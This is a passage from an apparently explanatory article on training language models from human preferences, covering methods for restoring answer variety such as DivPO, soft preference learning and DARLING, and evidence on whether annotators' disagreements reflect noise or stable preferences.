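| DivPO, ρ = 20% | 1,178 | 44.1% | 1,835 |
| DivPO, ρ = 40% | 1,455 | 42.3% | 2,138 |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 1,910 | 31.3% | 3,878 |

This version's abstract reports a 46.2% increase in diversity and a 2.4% better win rate, both at ρ = 40%. The 2.4% is again relative. The win rate rose by one percentage point, less than the standard error of about 1.4 points, so the test shows no reliable gain in quality over DPO. It also shows no loss, which matters more for a method that passes over the top-scoring answer. Longer answers contain more different words, and DivPO's were about 12% longer than DPO's, so length accounts for some of the 46.2%. But at ρ = 20%, DivPO's answers were slightly shorter than DPO's and still had 18% more different words.

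This test is the best evidence that DivPO can add variety with little loss of quality, because its judge was independent of the reward model that chose the pairs. It also shows that quality can fall quickly when ρ rises from 40% to 50%. At ρ = 50%, even a mediocre answer can be chosen as the preferred one if it scores in the upper half of the range.

### What DivPO does for the outvoted

DivPO doesn't help the four annotators in the running example who dislike A. The pooled rewards are 0.27 for A, 0 for C and −0.27 for B. At ρ = 30%, a possible winner must score within 0.16 of A, so only A qualifies. Similarly, B is the only possible loser. DivPO therefore trains the model to prefer A to B, as DPO does. Raising ρ to 50% makes C both a possible winner and a possible loser, but B still can't win. If the pool contains many wordings of A, DivPO will favour the rarer ones, but the four annotators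 will still get their least favourite answer.

B can win if the pool also contains something much worse. Suppose one sample is gibberish with a reward of −3. Thirty per cent of the reward range is now 0.98, so A, C and B all become possible winners, and DivPO trains the model to prefer the rarest of them to the gibberish. That might be B, but DivPO would choose it because the model seldom writes it, regardless of the four people who want it. If the model seldom wrote A, DivPO would favour the majority's favourite instead. Whether more varied wording tends to bring more varied viewpoints is an empirical question, but nothing in DivPO's procedure selects for them.

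### Temperature and prompting

Developers can also vary a model's answers without training it, usually by raising the temperature t, which replaces each token's probability p with a value proportional to p^(1/t). Rare tokens gain the most, including ones that make no sense. Suppose that at every step a model gives 99% to a sensible token and spreads the other 1% evenly over a thousand bad ones. At t = 1.4, the chance of picking a bad token rises from 1% to about 21%. In a story by a model that Slocum and colleagues sampled at that temperature, a scene with a doctor turns into fragments of computer code.

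Adjusting the temperature didn't solve the Astrid problem either. Lanchantin and colleagues found that it sharply reduced quality on the persona task. On the keyword task, they compared DivPO with two alternatives, changing the starting model's temperature and changing DPO's β. At any given level of quality, DivPO's lists were at least as varied as those from either alternative.

Filters make high temperatures safer by removing unlikely tokens before the model picks one. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, top-p keeps the most likely tokens up to a fixed total probability, and min-p drops any token that is much less likely than the most likely one. They add almost no computation and compete fairly well with the trained methods, as the next comparison shows.

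Prompting has been tested less. Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, repeatedly asked GPT-4o for a story very different from the ones it had already written. Its stories were still less varied than those of the small models they had trained on human writing. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may follow such a request better. In the whole-story experiment with DivPO, an ordinary model wrote more varied stories when it received more varied keywords, so a developer could try prompting with keywords drawn from a dictionary. Lanchantin and colleagues mention earlier work that put three random words into each story prompt, but note that this may not suit every writing task.

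### Changing the penalty

Slocum and colleagues apply the idea of temperature to whole answers and build it into training. Their method, soft preference learning, gives separate weights to the two parts of the KL penalty, the bonus for spread and the penalty for unlikely text, so the policy maximises

E[r(x,y)] + α·H(π) − β·H(π, π_ref)

H(π) is the policy's entropy, and H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy, the average of −log π_ref(y|x) over the policy's own answers. If α = β, this is standard training. The best policy is now

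π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(β/α) · exp(r(x,y)/α)

so α controls the sharpening, and a developer can raise it without tying the policy more closely to the reference model. With a 60:40 vote, β = 0.1 and an indifferent reference model, the policy gives the majority's answer 98% of the time at α = 0.1, 88% at α = 0.2, 69% at α = 0.5 and 60% at α = 1. The last setting is close to preference matching, but the reference model keeps a little influence. If it favours the majority's answer by 90:10, the policy gives that answer 65% of the time.

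In the running example, with α = 0.5, the model gives A 52% of the time, C 30% and B 18%. This is an improvement for the four, who saw B only 0.4% of the time under standard training. Soft preference learning therefore helps minorities in a way that DivPO doesn't. But the shares still come from the pooled reward, so the model gives A more often than C, even though C has the higher mean utility.

The method also has a version without reinforcement learning, which trains on pairs by minimising

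−log σ( α log[π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x)] − β log[π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

The ratio α/β acts as a temperature on the policy that DPO would have produced. Ordinary temperature rescales each token separately and can change which of two complete answers is more likely. Soft preference learning preserves that order, which Slocum and colleagues consider an important advantage. This can't fully explain the better text, because the two kinds of temperature give identical results when each token's probability doesn't depend on the tokens before it. The training data probably also help, since the loss compares only complete, readable answers.

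Tests of soft preference learning on Mistral-7B paired three measures of variety with three of quality, giving nine trade-offs. The method beat ordinary temperature on all nine, and beat every sampling method, including the three filters, on six. The quality of its answers also fell at high settings, but they never became mostly nonsense.

Variety can also help a model solve problems when it has many attempts. On primary-school maths problems that normally took the model more than 64 attempts, soft preference learning outperformed ordinary DPO by 10% and higher-temperature DPO by 4% when each had 128 attempts. It needed only 84 attempts to match ordinary DPO's result with 128. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems, because a model that will probably be right gains nothing by trying a different answer.

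*Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) had already tested different penalties. The standard one, KL(π ‖ π_ref), averages over the policy's own answers. An answer the policy stops giving drops out of the average, so its loss is not directly penalized. Liu and colleagues describe this kind of penalty as mode-seeking. Swapping the two models gives KL(π_ref ‖ π), which averages over the reference model's answers and becomes very large if the policy stops giving even one of them. According to Lanchantin and colleagues, this second penalty produced the most varied answers in the 2023 experiments but made the model less accurate, while the standard penalty did the opposite.

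*Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) instead maximises entropy subject to a minimum quality. If the minimum applies to the average reward, the best policy is proportional to exp(r/τ), with τ as large as the minimum permits. In the running example, a minimum of about 0.09 again gives A 52%, C 30% and B 18%. A minimum may be easier to set than α, because a developer can decide what quality is acceptable without guessing which α will produce it. However, the main version has no reference model, so the reward alone has to rule out nonsense. Xiao and colleagues' entropy bonus left OPT-1.3B unable to write natural text when nothing kept it close to the reference model. The 2026 paper's second version retains a limit on the KL divergence.

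### Rewarding distinctive answers

Chung and colleagues keep every comparison but give more weight to the ones with an unusual winner. They measure how far each story is from the others written for the same prompt, using a model that represents texts as points in a space. They rescale these distances into weights so that, for each prompt, the least distinctive story gets 0 and the average is 1. They then multiply the DPO loss for each pair by the winner's weight. DivPO uses only one pair per prompt, so this method uses more of a fixed collection of writing.

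The data came from an online forum where people post story ideas and others write the stories. Readers' votes measured quality. With weights that combined meaning and style, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote stories nearly as varied as the forum's own, and a reward model trained on the votes scored them only slightly below GPT-4o's.

Five of the researchers also judged these stories, without knowing which model had written each one. They read summaries of four stories from each model. They preferred the weighted model's best story to GPT-4o's in 68% of cases and GPT-4o's in 24%, and they found the weighted model's stories more varied every time. Compared with ordinary DPO, they found its stories more varied in 62% of cases and less varied in 26%. Their agreement with one another about variety in the DPO comparison was only slightly better than chance, so the advantage over DPO was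 not obvious to readers. The difference in quality between these two models was not statistically significant.

Chung and colleagues compared their method with DivPO on the same forum data and found that theirs produced more varied output, while DivPO usually had slightly higher quality scores. The weighted method did badly when no prompt had more than four stories, probably because too many winners had a weight of zero. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 restored quality but reduced variety somewhat.

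Here too, weighting answers by distinctiveness can teach the policy to favour one that most readers rejected. If 60 people prefer A to B, 40 prefer B to A, and the weights are 0.5 for A and 1.5 for B, the weighted votes are 30 for A and 60 for B, so the policy would learn to favour B. That may be welcome in fiction but is harder to defend for medical advice.

DivPO works only with losses that compare pairs, so reinforcement learning needs a different approach. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) build diversity into the reward in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. Their method, DARLING, samples several answers to a prompt and uses a trained classifier to group those that mean the same thing. It then multiplies each answer's quality score by the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning.

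Suppose four jokes all have a quality score of 0.9 and two of them rely on the same pun. Each of those two differs from only two of the other three jokes, so its reward falls to two-thirds of 0.9, or 0.6, while the other two jokes keep 0.9. Group Relative Policy Optimization, the standard algorithm that DARLING builds on, raises the probability of answers that score above the group's average. It therefore makes the shared pun less likely and the other two jokes more likely, whereas four equal scores would have provided no training signal. Because quality is multiplied by diversity, an answer with zero quality gets no reward for being different.

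Li and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama on 10,000 user requests and included DivPO among the methods they compared. In the table, the win rates come from GPT-4o, and the last column gives the number of answers that differ in meaning.

| Training | General win rate | Creative-writing win rate | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.9% | 7.1% | 5.28 |
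| Standard reinforcement learning | 48.7% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
| Extra reward for unlikely answers | 45.6% | 59.5% | 3.53 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 54.4% | 4.34 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 68.8% | 5.49 |

DivPO gave twice as many distinct answers as standard reinforcement learning, but their quality was somewhat lower. The comparison isn't entirely fair to DivPO, because it used a different training algorithm and the table has no ordinary DPO result. Still, the table shows that DivPO recovered only part of the starting model's variety of meaning. In Lanchantin and colleagues' test, DivPO at ρ = 40% used more different words than the starting model, so counting words can make DivPO look more diverse than comparing meanings does.

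DARLING had the best quality and the most variety, and it also beat standard reinforcement learning on both measures with a 70-billion-parameter model. Li and colleagues think variety helps a model discover better answers during training, and they also report gains on competition mathematics. These results, along with DivPO's at moderate settings, suggest that more variety doesn't always lower quality. Standard training seems to reduce variety more than good quality requires, so restoring some of it can leave quality unchanged or even improve it. Larger increases can lower quality, as they did for DivPO at ρ = 50% and for soft preference learning at high temperatures.

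Work from 2026 mostly extends these ideas. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) measures the variety of a group of answers by the determinant of a matrix of their similarities. For two answers with similarity s, this is 1 − s², or 0.75 when s = 0.5 and 0.19 when s = 0.9. In larger groups, repetition can lower the determinant much more than it lowers the average distance between answers. For example, four answers that consist of two identical pairs can still be far apart on average, but their determinant is zero.

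*CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) teaches a single model to mark some passages of its text as creative and to write them more freely, like a model before preference training. Annotators found its stories more creative than those of the ordinary trained model in 70.3% of cases. It was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning, with a score about five points higher on a set of competition maths problems. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) starts earlier, by training the base model on varied creative writing before any reinforcement learning.

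### Different words and different stories

Each of these methods can increase only the kind of variety that its measure detects. Under DivPO's word-frequency measure, two stories with the same plot but different vocabulary count as different. DARLING's classifier should treat some such stories as similar, but it can also encourage padding. When a user asked for one website that sells leather wallets and said that no reasoning was needed, the original 70-billion-parameter Llama answered "Amazon" all four times. After DARLING training, it named Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy, each with several lines of reasoning. Li and colleagues present the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully different because they give different reasons, but a shopper would probably consider them the same suggestion.

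Fiction has patterns that are harder to measure than wording or topic. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) tracks themes, emotion and style across four training stages of one model family, and reports that training after the base stage narrows the range of all three. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* examines each story's emotional arc and opening. Arcs and openings both collapsed into a few types even after training designed to preserve diversity. Such training had appeared successful in earlier evaluations, which relied on vocabulary and overall similarity.

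## Is annotators' disagreement information or error?

Every alternative to single-reward training, except the methods that only vary a model's answers, assumes that people who choose different answers want different things. Pooling their votes is the right way to cancel mistakes if annotators are mostly careless, but it discards real differences in preference if each person would make the same choice again. Many annotators may also have no preference between the two answers and choose one only because the form requires it.

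*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement "noise" when it comes from inattention or unclear guidelines, and "signal" when it comes from people's own beliefs and experience. These categories can overlap. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) points out that different groups may read the same ambiguous text differently, so unclear wording can also produce stable disagreement.

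### One 60:40 vote from three populations

A 60:40 vote for A over B can come from a group that is firmly divided, uniformly hesitant or mostly indifferent. The table compares these three groups, with 100 annotators in each.

| Population | Two different people disagree | One person switches when asked again | Choices with a tie option (A / tie / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed: 60 always choose A, 40 always choose B | 48% | 0% | 60 / 0 / 40 |
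| Hesitant: everyone chooses A six times in ten | 48% | 48% | 60 / 0 / 40 |
| Mostly indifferent: 20 prefer A, 80 choose at random | 48% | 40% | 20 / 80 / 0 |

In all three cases, single-reward training at β = 0.1 again gives A about 98% of the time. In the opposed population, this leaves 40 people with an answer they don't want. In the mostly indifferent one, it does no harm, because the 20 people who care get their choice and the other 80 don't mind.

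*What Does Disagreement Mean?* gives a general rule for telling such cases apart. Let m be a person's chance of choosing A minus their chance of choosing B, and let μ be the average of m across people. A 60:40 vote means that μ = 0.2. Two different people disagree with probability (1 − μ²)/2, and one person asked twice switches with probability (1 − E[m²])/2. Subtracting the second from the first gives

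(disagreement between people) − (switching by one person) = τ/2

where τ is the variance of m across people, the part of the disagreement that persists. It is 0.96 for the opposed population, 0 for the hesitant one and 0.16 for the mostly indifferent one. A single anonymous choice per person determines only μ. It leaves τ unknown, along with the share of hidden ties, which for a 60:40 vote could be anything up to 80%.

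Developers therefore need to ask some people the same question twice, offer a tie option, and use the ties for something other than the pooled reward. The usual convention, which Halpern and colleagues mention, counts a tie as half a vote for each answer. In the mostly indifferent population, this gives A 20 + 40 = 60 votes, a total that again doesn't show that most people were indifferent.

Repeat questions can also make preferences look more stable than they are, because annotators who remember their first choice may repeat it to be consistent. Annotators may also choose consistently because they misunderstand the instructions in the same way each time. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give the example of different annotators taking "helpful" to mean informative, emotionally supportive or actionable. Each could be consistent, but clearer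 instructions might remove the disagreement. Asking annotators to explain their choices would help detect such misunderstandings.

Another test is to compare agreement within groups with agreement between them. If the 60 all belonged to one age group and the 40 to another, people would always agree within their age group and never across the two. But if the split were unrelated to any recorded trait, any two people would agree about 52% of the time whether or not they shared a group, even though all 100 held firm views. Higher agreement within groups than between them is therefore good evidence of stable disagreement, but its absence is only weak evidence of error.

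*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) extends this idea by dividing the variation in a dataset among the items, the annotators and the interaction between them. If most of the variation comes from the items, a developer can reasonably assume that each has one right answer. If annotators differ a great deal, both overall and in how they interpret particular items, the developer should model them individually. *NUTMEG* (2025) proposes a model that estimates annotators' competence while keeping their genuine disagreements, so that developers can remove errors before training.

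### How often annotators disagree, and over what

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets that kept every annotator's judgement. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. They could report a tie, and they marked each preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored both answers in each of about 12,000 pairs for helpfulness, from 1 to 5. The researchers called a pair diverging if annotators preferred different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one annotator who strongly preferred it.

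The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the likely causes of disagreement into ten categories. A pair could fall into several categories. The table leaves out two kinds of dispute over refusals that each affected at most 5% of pairs.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
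| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusing on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues (2024) conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotators' errors. Their evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because ordinary slips could also produce a lot of disagreement. If four annotators all preferred the same answer but each independently marked the wrong one 12% of the time, they would still disagree on about 40% of pairs. Slips are a less plausible explanation when annotators strongly prefer opposite answers.

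The causes of disagreement are also the researchers' inferences from the text. One prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long. Length is a sensible guess at why annotators split, but people who don't care about length might have split too. The researchers agreed only moderately with each other when labelling causes, with scores of 0.59 and 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

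Their tests of reward models are more conclusive. On HelpSteer2, a reward model trained to predict the annotators' combined scores rated the two answers 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on the better one, and 0.86 points apart when most annotators saw a tie. When annotators strongly preferred opposite answers, the gap was 1.34 points, closer to the gap for agreement than to the gap for ties.

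A small gap between the rewards a model gives two responses does not indicate that annotators disagreed about them. When the size of the gap was used to tell a strongly divisive pair of responses from one that wasn't, ordinary reward models identified the divisive pair only 40% to 49% of the time, even when trained on every individual vote. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

A reward model that predicts a mean and a spread for each answer did better. It reached 61.5% on MultiPref and 58.2% on HelpSteer2, and was as accurate as the ordinary model at predicting individual votes. Another version, which predicts the whole distribution of scores from 1 to 5, reached 64.8% on HelpSteer2. If disagreement came only from random slips, the text would not help predict it, so these results are some evidence that disagreement has systematic causes. But the models may partly be detecting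 pairs that are hard to judge.

Automatic judges also fail to reflect disagreement. On MultiPref, an AI judge with a standard prompt declared a winner in 73.8% of the pairs where people disagreed about which answer was better and 73.1% of the pairs where they agreed. When people disagreed and one answer complied with a request while the other refused, the judge chose the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A win rate from such a judge can therefore count one side of a real dispute as correct.

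### Whether people repeat their choices

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small direct test in which ten people compared pairs of answers and, three days later, judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. When their first preference had been slight, they preferred the same answer again in 17 of 29 comparisons (59%).

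Someone who picks their usual favourite 80% of the time would make the same choice twice with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so the overall result is about what real but unreliable preferences would produce. The figure for slight preferences comes from only 29 comparisons and is compatible with a coin toss. The scale also allowed "about the same", so some changes may have been moves to the middle rather than reversals. Ten people are too few to settle the matter, but the result gives some reason not to treat a single choice as a fixed trait.

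Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated judgements in PRISM, a dataset with ratings from about 1,500 people in 75 countries. They found 683 cases in which one person had rated two identical or nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of these cases (20%), the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They also report that the median annotator was inconsistent in more than half of their own cases, so the lower overall figure must be largely due to a few people with many consistent ratings.

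Changes in ratings don't always mean changes in preference. Someone who becomes stricter may lower every score by 20 points and still rank the answers in the same order. PRISM also can't show how often people disagree about the same answers, because only one person rated the answers to each prompt.

### Forced choices between acceptable answers

*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) let participants accept any number of answers instead of forcing them to choose one. Twenty Malaysian participants judged answers to 107 prompts on subjects such as language, religion and working life. Each prompt had three AI-written answers, and three participants marked each answer as acceptable or unacceptable. In 70% of cases, a participant accepted more than one answer to the prompt. For 85 prompts (79%), at least two answers each had the support of two or more of the three participants.

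Chua and colleagues argue that picking a single winner discards answers that most people accept, and that forced choices may create the clear preferences they appear to measure. For one prompt about a village proverb, all three judges accepted an answer that gave practical advice, and two also accepted one that explained the proverb as a gentle invitation. A dataset of forced choices would record one of these answers as the loser, even though most of the judges accepted both.

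Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If every acceptance were an independent draw at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have at least two answers with majority support. The 79% figure therefore reflects how readily people accepted answers in general, and by itself it isn't evidence of distinct cultural viewpoints.

The study also reports that answers in position A won 57 prompts and answers in position C won only 14, although they had majority support on similar numbers of prompts (79 for A and 73 for C). But 44 prompts had a tie for first place, so the gap in wins may depend heavily on how the researchers broke ties.

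A person may find two answers acceptable and still want one much more. Even so, the study shows how a forced choice can misrepresent what people think. If ten people find both answers acceptable but split 6:4 when forced to choose, a method that learns separate rewards will fit those rewards to a conflict that hardly exists.

### When the answers hide the disagreement

Votes can also understate how much people differ, because annotators can choose only from the answers offered. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bereaved user who writes to a chatbot. Some people would want an answer that affirms their faith, and others would want a secular one. If both answers offered are secular, the annotators' choices don't reveal this difference.

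To measure the problem, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose from four answers. One was an ordinary answer from the language model Llama-3.3-70B, and the researchers had prepared the other three, with one balanced answer and one at each end of a scale of values. The analysis used two scales from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress individual autonomy. A person's score on each scale was the average of their choices, counting one end as 0, the balanced answer as 0.5 and the other end as 1.

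In every country, scores clustered around the balanced point, but a substantial share of people fell clearly into each of the four combinations of values. Zhang and colleagues (2025) take this as evidence of varied preferences. But some of the spread must be noise. If the prompts divide evenly between the scales, each person's score on one scale is based on about seven choices. If everyone chose at random among the three prepared answers, scores would also cluster around 0.5, and about a quarter of people would still score above 0.7 or below 0.3. To see how much of the spread is stable, one could check whether people who chose traditional answers on half of their prompts also did so on the other half.

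The findings about the models are clearer. The researchers gave the same prompts to 21 models in English, and nearly all the models' scores were on the secular and self-expression sides. Only 41% of people's scores fell within the models' range. Four ordinary samples from one model included at least one traditional answer 15% of the time on average, and at least one "survival" answer 30% of the time. When the researchers instead asked a model to write four answers representing diverse values, these figures rose to 60% and 53%.

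The variety of answers affects what training can learn. The researchers used GPT-4o to choose answers in PRISM according to each of the four values, then fine-tuned models on those choices. Win rates against the untrained model stayed close to 50% with PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, but rose to between 70% and 90% with the deliberately varied answers. Because GPT-4o both made the choices and judged the results, the experiment tests whether models can learn a consistent preference, not whether people hold it. It does show that recruiting more varied annotators isn't enough if they all see similar answers.

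The team then collected Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons of varied answers, made by 3,603 people in the five countries. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so their choices can be compared within and between groups. The median person made 67 comparisons, against 19 in PRISM. Annotators explained their choice in 44% of cases.

### Which kinds of question divide people

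For routine exchanges, the evidence suggests that disagreement is noise. One PRISM participant rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which people had given clearly different ratings to identical content, and judged that in 25 of them there was no real preference to measure. This proportion can't be generalised to all ratings, because they had selected the cases for inconsistency. They also judged each case by whether its content gave any plausible basis for a preference, which was bound to single out trivial exchanges. But averaging the ratings of such exchanges does little harm.

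Slight preferences between two decent answers look close to indifference, both in the repeat test and in the Malaysian study, so developers should hesitate to build a personal reward on them. Differences over length, format and technical level are more promising, since they are common and have obvious reasons. Still, *Diverging Preferences* does not establish that someone who picks the shorter answer today will do so next week, and Eldagla and colleagues found that individual weights brought no reliable gain on PRISM or Community Alignment.

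Disagreement caused by an unclear request needs different treatment. If someone asks when Malaysia became independent, 1957 is right for the Federation of Malaya, but Malaysia itself was formed in 1963. Annotators may consistently choose different years without disagreeing about any fact, and the model can give both or ask what the user means. When annotators disagree over a mistake in one of the answers, pooling their votes is reasonable, although checking the answer would be better.

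Judgements of harm mix noise with real differences. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's ratings of differently worded prompts with the same meaning. About 71% of the ratings were within 15 points of each other, but 17% were more than 30 apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. The less consistent annotators also rated content as less harmful, by 13 points on average, and removing them changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Their error runs in a consistent direction, so averaging wouldn't cancel it. But the consistent annotators aren't necessarily right, since people who rate nearly everything close to 100 will also be consistent.

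The best evidence of stable disagreement concerns politics, religion and group identity. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians in which 49% supported continued privileges for Malays and other indigenous groups and 48% favoured equal treatment. Among Malay respondents, 73% supported the privileges, while 65% of East Malaysians favoured equal treatment. Careless answers wouldn't divide this closely along ethnic and regional lines.

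People don't always disagree, even on political questions. In about half of Bakker and colleagues' rounds, nobody dissented from the group's initial side. People can also hold a firm opinion on an issue without firmly preferring one answer about it to another. One PRISM participant rated the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Even when disagreement is stable, comparisons can't in general show how much each side has at stake.

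## Do the alternatives beat a single reward on real people's judgements?

Some disagreement between annotators is noise, and a method that fits noise can do worse than one that averages it out. To find out whether the alternatives help, researchers have to use real people's choices to compare them with single-reward training.

### What a fair test needs

Both models in a comparison should start from the same base model and learn from the same judgements, because the choice of data can matter as much as the method. MaxMin-RLHF's lead, for example, shrank when the single-reward model also learned from an even mix of users. Researchers should also tune the single-reward model, including the value of β, as carefully as the new one, and train it on every vote. Otherwise they may credit the new method with fixing problems caused by sharpening or majority labels.

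The disagreement should come from recorded annotators, because invented users who always disagree make any single reward fail by design.

Researchers should report results for each group as well as the average, which requires them to say whose preferences count. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works on pluralistic alignment and related areas. Only 29 specified both what the model should do when people disagree and which measured population defines success. They also warn that a system can predict individuals' preferences accurately without covering the range of views in a population.

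Finally, people should judge the trained model's answers, because a reward that predicts choices better doesn't guarantee a better policy. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) describes a blind test of this kind with 960 participants. But the test compared two ways of learning a user's preferences against random selection, so it can't show whether either one beats a pooled reward. People had a more limited role in *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), where five annotators divided up 5,660 prepared answers and checked their quality. These checks make the benchmark more reliable but don't measure how people's preferences differ.

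*A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that studies in this area have no common evaluation. Each comparison below uses some record of real people's opinions, but none meets all of these conditions.

### Five ways to handle disagreement

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender. An uncensored model with seven billion parameters wrote the answers. It was instructed to write some of them in a particular way, such as with empathy or as someone who believes in patriarchy. Each participant rated five answers on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity and openness, stereotypical bias, and helpfulness. In total, participants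 gave 27,375 ratings of 1,761 answers, with about three people rating each answer.

Raters differed in about 85% of cases, counting even the difference between "agree" and "strongly agree". The differences between social groups were smaller than the paper's summary suggests. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's, which the summary describes as men rating answers 18% less toxic. If 30% of women called an answer toxic, about 26% of men would. For emotional awareness, the odds of a higher rating were 44% higher among Black participants than among White participants, and 27% higher among conservatives than among liberals. There was no reliable difference between Americans and Germans on any scale. People also disagreed a good deal within each group, with agreement scores for toxicity between 0.33 and 0.44 (1 is perfect agreement).

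The researchers then fine-tuned seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o-mini score the models' answers. It scored toxicity from 0 to 1 and emotional awareness as either 0 or 1. The main experiment used DPO with five ways of handling disagreement about toxicity.

| Rule | Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings | Every rater's judgement | −0.242 |
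| Average | The mean, rounded to the nearest point | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | The most common rating, with ties broken at random | −0.158 |
| Random selection | One rater's judgement | −0.146 |
| Full consensus | Only answers that every rater scored the same | −0.039 |

Keeping all ratings reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries information that developers should preserve. But each of the five rules trains a single policy with a single DPO loss, and "all ratings" is pooled single-reward training. The experiment is a good argument against reducing votes to majority labels. It doesn't test separate rewards, max-min training or any other alternative to a single reward.

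The results also fit the view that much of the disagreement is error, because averaging, a standard way to reduce noise, did about as well as keeping every rating. If three people rate an answer 2, 4 and 5, averaging gives 3.67, which rounds to 4, while majority voting picks one of the three ratings at random because none has a majority. Full consensus probably did badly simply because it would have discarded roughly 85% of the answers.

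In another experiment, the researchers trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. For emotional awareness, liberals' ratings produced scores 0.049 higher than conservatives', and White participants' ratings produced scores 0.046 higher than Black participants'. In each case, the model trained on the stricter group's ratings scored better. But GPT-4o-mini assigned the emotional awareness scores. The researchers didn't ask Black readers, who might have found the model trained on Black participants' ratings more emotionally aware. Two experts agreed with about 85% of the 50 automatic scores they checked, but that doesn't show whether Black readers would agree.

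More detailed ratings helped too. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with the five-point scale, 0.225 with three points and 0.198 with two. The researchers made the shorter scales by merging the original ratings, and the two-point scale also left out neutral ratings, so it had less data.

In joint training on toxicity and emotional awareness, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and raised emotional awareness by 0.084. Group Relative Policy Optimization reduced toxicity by only 0.020 and raised emotional awareness by only 0.029. It may have been at a disadvantage because it learns from new answers that the model writes during training, whereas participants had rated only existing ones.

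Despite the paper's title, Ali and colleagues deny that developers must trade safety against inclusion, and say that inclusive methods made their models safer. The clearest trade-off they found was between two training goals, reducing toxicity and increasing emotional awareness. DPO on toxicity ratings alone reduced toxicity by 0.243, and adding the emotional-awareness ratings made that reduction about a third smaller. Adding them brought no reliable gain in emotional awareness, which rose by 0.068 to 0.084 whichever ratings they used. It remains unclear whether inclusion reduces safety, because the researchers didn't measure how acceptable each group found the trained models' answers.

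### Personal rewards on recorded choices

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) tested personal rewards in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*. They used the choices of 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from unnamed models, and 723 participants in PRISM. They kept material that should favour personalisation: prompts that GPT-4o-mini rated as open to personal preference, and pairs of answers on which five AI judges disagreed strongly. The table gives the share of choices that each reward predicted correctly, using a Llama model with eight billion parameters.

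| Reward | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled Bradley–Terry | 68.3% | 64.3% |
| Hidden variable for each user (Poddar and colleagues) | 54.9% | 58.2% |
| Mixture of shared prototypes (Chen and colleagues) | 56.7% | 54.2% |
| Prediction from a few of the user's choices (Group Preference Optimization) | 56.7% | 56.5% |

The pooled reward won easily, but the comparison was uneven because it learned from the unfiltered datasets. These include about 23,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, whereas the filtered Chatbot Arena benchmark contains only 1,338. The result shows that a developer with many ordinary comparisons shouldn't discard them in order to personalise, but it doesn't show that pooling works better when the amount of data is fixed.

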